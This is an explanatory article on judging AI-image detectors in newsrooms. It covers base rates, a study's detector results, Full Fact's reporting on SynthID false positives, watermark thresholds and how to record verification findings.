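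General models may do better partly because they can compare a picture with what they have learned about the world. Kimi K3 flagged a fabricated picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, and its explanation cited the real sign's survival of the January 2025 wildfires. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the same picture because the light and terrain looked consistent. However, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have seen these fabrications, or articles exposing them, during training, which could affect the results. The advantage may therefore be smaller for new pictures.

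Some of the labels are based on fact-checkers' SynthID results, so a false positive from that tool could have led to a genuine photograph being labeled as fake.

The general models were instructed to count AI enhancement as fake, but not ordinary cropping, compression or colour adjustment. By that definition, a model would be correct to flag an image of a real scene that somebody had sharpened with AI.

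### How likely a flag is to be right

The chance that a flag is right depends on the detector's error rates and on how common AI-made images are among those checked. If p is their share, then:

chance that a flag is right = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

In the test by Yu and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, with a recall of 60.0% and a false-positive rate of 1.57%. Suppose a newsroom uses it to check 10,000 images, of which 1% are AI-made. It catches 60 of the 100 AI images but also flags about 155 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only 28% of its flags are correct. If 10% of the images are AI-made, it catches 600 and wrongly flags about 141, so 81% of its flags are correct.

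B-Free, the most accurate visual detector in the test, had a recall of 36.3% and a false-positive rate of 3.13%. The table also gives the chance that an image the detector passed is AI-made.

| Share of images that are AI-made | Gemini flag is right | B-Free flag is right | AI-made despite Gemini pass | AI-made despite B-Free pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 92% | 29% | 40% |
| 10% | 81% | 56% | 4% | 7% |
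| 1% | 28% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

A newsroom that screens every photograph from its own staff is probably near the bottom row or below it. A fact-checker who investigates only pictures with a suspicious history may be nearer the top. Nobody knows the exact share, so it makes sense to check whether the decision changes across several values.

The same calculation is easier with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an image is AI-made by the detector's recall divided by its false-positive rate. This ratio is about 38 for Gemini and 12 for B-Free. After a Gemini flag, odds of 1 to 99 become about 38 to 99, which is the 28% probability in the table. A strong reason to trust the photograph, such as a known photographer supplying the camera file, lowers the odds both before and after the flag.

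These percentages are imprecise. Gemini wrongly flagged only 10 of the 638 photographs, so the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.9% to 2.9%. If 1% of images are AI-made, the chance that a flag is right could be anywhere from about 17% to 42%. Two news websites also supplied 378 of the photographs, and pictures that have passed through phone apps and group chats could produce a different rate.

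### The earliest copy and its history

Every step after the picture is taken can add or remove signals, so an editor should ask for the file from the camera or phone instead of relying on a forwarded copy or screenshot.

World Press Photo's *Verification process* is a useful model. In its 2026 contest, entrants still under consideration had to supply the file as the camera recorded it. They could send either a RAW file, which holds the sensor data before normal processing, or a series of at least seven full-size JPEGs, with three frames before the entry and three after it. Smartphone users had to email the unedited photograph directly from the phone, also as part of a series.

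Neighbouring frames help because people, shadows and the camera move slightly between them. Someone who fabricated the entry would also have to fabricate a consistent series, which makes deception harder but not impossible. Many honest photographers have only one frame, so a missing series is not evidence of fakery.

The list of processing should include the phone's camera mode, each editing program and the functions used in it, and every service that transmitted the file. It should include even steps that seem harmless, because in the Inpainting Exchange study, just encoding and decoding genuine photographs with an autoencoder made one detector flag 91% of them.

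Checking the earliest copy with the same tool narrows down the cause of a flag. If the tool flags only the later copy, the cause is probably a change made between the two, either processing or an edit to the scene. If it flags both, later processing can't be the only cause, but the phone's own software could be. One pair of copies can suggest a cause for one image, but it takes many pairs to show how often a change has that effect.

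### Comparing an edit with its original

When an original exists, a person who compares the two versions may see what a detector misses. In one case, somebody removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and flagged the edit, but the missing vehicles are obvious when the two pictures are side by side.

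Yu and colleagues tested systems on 20 such edits, made from 18 originals, and counted a pair as correct only if a system judged both the original and the edit correctly. Gemini did best with 8 of 20, Kimi got 7, and B-Free got 4. Random guessing would get about 5. On 17 of the pairs, most of the systems accepted both versions.

There is only weak evidence that comparing a detector's scores for the two images, instead of its verdicts, can identify the edited version. B-Free scored the edit higher than the original in 13 of the 20 pairs, and three other visual detectors each did so in 14. Coin tosses would produce 14 or more out of 20 about 6% of the time, and the researchers compared ten detectors, which made such a result more likely to appear by chance.

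### Captions and other text around the picture

A picture taken from a social media post often comes with a caption, account name or generator's logo. For 126 of the AI images, Yu and colleagues tested both the full post and a crop containing only the picture. Cropping raised recall for eight of the ten visual detectors and lowered it for seven of the eight general models. The table shows the average change in percentage points, grouped by what the crop removed. The researchers could not classify the remaining ten images.

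| What the crop removed | Images | Visual detectors | General models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generator's mark or AI label | 25 | +3.6 | −23.0 |
| Text about the claim | 44 | +5.2 | −10.8 |
| Both | 12 | +5.8 | −44.8 |
| Neither | 35 | +4.6 | +1.1 |

The general models were evidently using the text. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected one post about a train because of a visible watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. After cropping removed the watermark, the model accepted the picture as plausible news footage. The visual detectors seem to have improved mainly because cropping removed the surroundings, rather than because it enlarged the picture. In a follow-up test of two of these detectors, the researchers blurred everything around the picture but kept the picture at its original size. DDA caught 2 more images than in the full posts, the same gain as from cropping. PE-518, which the researchers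 had trained themselves, caught 3 more, compared with 5 more after cropping.

Checking both the cropped and uncropped versions is therefore useful, but the two results answer different questions. If a general model flags only the uncropped version, the flag may have come from the caption or logo. Such a mark can be good evidence, but the user can read it directly and should check who added it. All the cropped images were AI-made, so the test does not show whether a misleading caption can make a model flag a genuine photograph.

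### Five politicians' photographs

A single flag from the SynthID Detector can be hard to interpret. In October 2026, Full Fact reported that the detector's new public version had labelled five apparently genuine pictures from British politicians' accounts as "made or edited with Google AI". They included pictures of a group of campaigners in a car park, an MP on a tram and an MP's guide dog. The politicians or their staff said they had not knowingly used AI.

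Full Fact calls these "likely false positives" because it could not rule out a small, unnoticed AI edit, such as automatic brightening. Someone who sincerely denies editing a picture can vouch only for what they know about the file. Stephen Thompson, the councillor who posted the car park picture, allowed for this by saying he had not "knowingly" edited it.

A version of the tool for journalists shows where it found the watermark. In the car park picture it highlighted the trees in the background, with "high confidence", and in the dog's picture it highlighted a patch of grass. Neither is an obvious place for a deceptive edit, so a meaningful change to the scene is less likely. But the location doesn't rule one out, since someone could have removed litter from the grass.

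Google replied that checking images without any prior suspicion of AI editing makes an occasional false positive more likely. This is the base-rate argument. When people check many pictures they have no reason to suspect, a larger share of the flags will be false, even though the tool is no more likely to flag any particular genuine photograph. The argument works only if the suspicion has some basis. A rumour that a rival invents about a photograph does not make it more likely to be AI-made.

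Google updated the tool on 15 October, a few days after Full Fact contacted the company. The verdict for all five pictures changed to "Unsure", with a note that AI might have made a very small edit or somebody might have tampered with the image. The files were the same, so only Google's rule for reporting them had changed. After the update, the tool still flagged a picture that the MP Órfhlaith Begley had posted from a care home. She too said that it involved no AI.

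The investigation did not measure how often the tool raises false alarms. Five errors would be alarming among 50 genuine photographs but not among 50,000. Full Fact had used the tool almost daily for months and found that it helped identify many AI images.

### Why a watermark reader can raise a false alarm

A watermark detector calculates a score and compares it with a threshold, much as other classifiers do. An unmarked photograph can happen to score highly, so false positives are possible. Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* argues instead that a tool which only looks for a watermark should eliminate them.

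The threshold involves a compromise. Suppose, for example, that unmarked images score 0 on average, marked images score 4 on average after heavy editing, and both groups' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Unmarked images flagged | Edited, marked images caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 95% |

Lowering the threshold catches more of the marked images that people have compressed or cropped, but flags ten times as many unmarked ones. A stronger watermark would separate marked from unmarked images better, but people might then see it.

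In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the watermark that Google offers to partners. They set the detection threshold to give an average of 0.1% false positives under severe alterations, and applied 30 kinds of alteration to 10,000 photographs. The detector found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each alteration was random, and 98.1% after the most severe combinations. At the same false positive rate, the detector for StegaStamp, a scheme known for surviving printing, found only about a quarter of its marks after random spatial changes. A watermark that withstands one kind of change may therefore fail under another.

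The system's developers got these results with a different version from the public tool, so 0.1% is not the public tool's measured false-positive rate. Even at that rate, a tool would falsely flag about 1,000 of every million unmarked photographs.

Gowal and colleagues also describe how a reader can decline to give a verdict. It compares the image's score with those of n unmarked images that the developers set aside. If m of them score at least as high, then:

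p-value = (1 + m) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the image being tested, the p-value is 5 / 10,000, or 0.0005. An unmarked image would rarely score that high, so the reader can report a watermark. A similar comparison with marked images shows whether the score is too low for a watermark to be likely. The developers can limit both kinds of error by having the reader give no verdict on images with scores in between. The paper appeared a year before the public tool's "Unsure" verdict, so it does not show how Google now chooses the cut-offs. A user cannot conclude from "Unsure" that the photograph is genuine or that someone edited it.

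### Evidence outside the pixels

The best evidence about an event often comes from other records of it, which can be checked without a detector. For example, a fabricated aerial view of a hurricane-damaged hospital in Jamaica did not match the building's actual layout. A picture of Australian ministers in luxury-brand clothes fooled 22 of the 24 systems that Yu and colleagues tested, but fact-checkers found the original press photograph.

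An editor can ask where the photographer stood, who else was present and whether other people photographed the same scene. A reverse image search may find an older copy. Weather records, street views and known buildings can confirm the date or place, but none of these shows that every detail is unaltered.

Signed metadata can add strong evidence about a file's history, depending on how secure the signing device is. Young and colleagues argue that a conventional camera without an internet connection cannot provide a high-confidence record unless its hardware protects the signing process. Newer versions of the C2PA standard therefore let a certificate include the device's level of security. Most genuine photographs still have no signed record, so its absence should not count against the photographer.

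### Trying altered copies until one gives the wanted answer

A person who doubts a verdict may be tempted to crop, resize or compress the image and check it again. If they stop as soon as they get the answer they want, the result means very little. Suppose a detector has a 5% chance of flagging each altered copy of a genuine photograph. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 20 tries is:

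1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Copies of one photograph are not independent, so the average chance is normally below 64%, but still higher than the 5% for a single try. The same problem arises in reverse if someone keeps altering a flagged image until the tool passes it.

A small change in presentation can alter verdicts. In the blurring test by Yu and colleagues, DDA caught 43 of the 126 AI images in both the blurred and the cropped form, but its verdicts on the two forms differed for 16 images. A person who tried both forms could choose the verdict they preferred for those 16.

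Using many different tools creates a similar problem. Yu and colleagues paired each general model with each visual detector and counted a flag from either one as a positive result. Recall typically rose by 9.4 points, but the false-positive rate rose by 9.0. Only 35 of the 80 pairs had higher balanced accuracy than the general model alone.

Anyone judging a verdict should decide in advance which copy of the image and which tool will count. These are normally the earliest copy and a tool with measured error rates on similar images. Altered copies can still help explain a flag, as long as the record includes every result, not just the most striking one.

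### Writing down the result

A useful note separates what the tool reported from what the person concluded. An invented example might read:

"The detector reported a watermark in the copy posted on Facebook but not in the file the photographer sent from her phone. Three neighbouring frames show the same people in the same places. She used an app to brighten the posted copy, and we do not know whether that app uses generative AI. We found no sign that the scene had been altered."

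This note supports publishing the phone file with normal caution, but not calling the posted copy "fake" or claiming that no AI software has ever processed it. If the photographer had no earlier copy and nobody else had recorded the scene, the conclusion might be that the origin is unknown. In that case, an editor can hold the picture back if it is the only evidence for a serious claim, and a moderator can leave a harmless holiday photograph unlabelled.

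Young and colleagues recommend that providers of public verification tools consider displaying only high-confidence results, and that companies give forensic investigators access to the weaker signals. A moderator can likewise treat an unconfirmed flag as a reason to investigate, without labeling the photograph "AI-generated".
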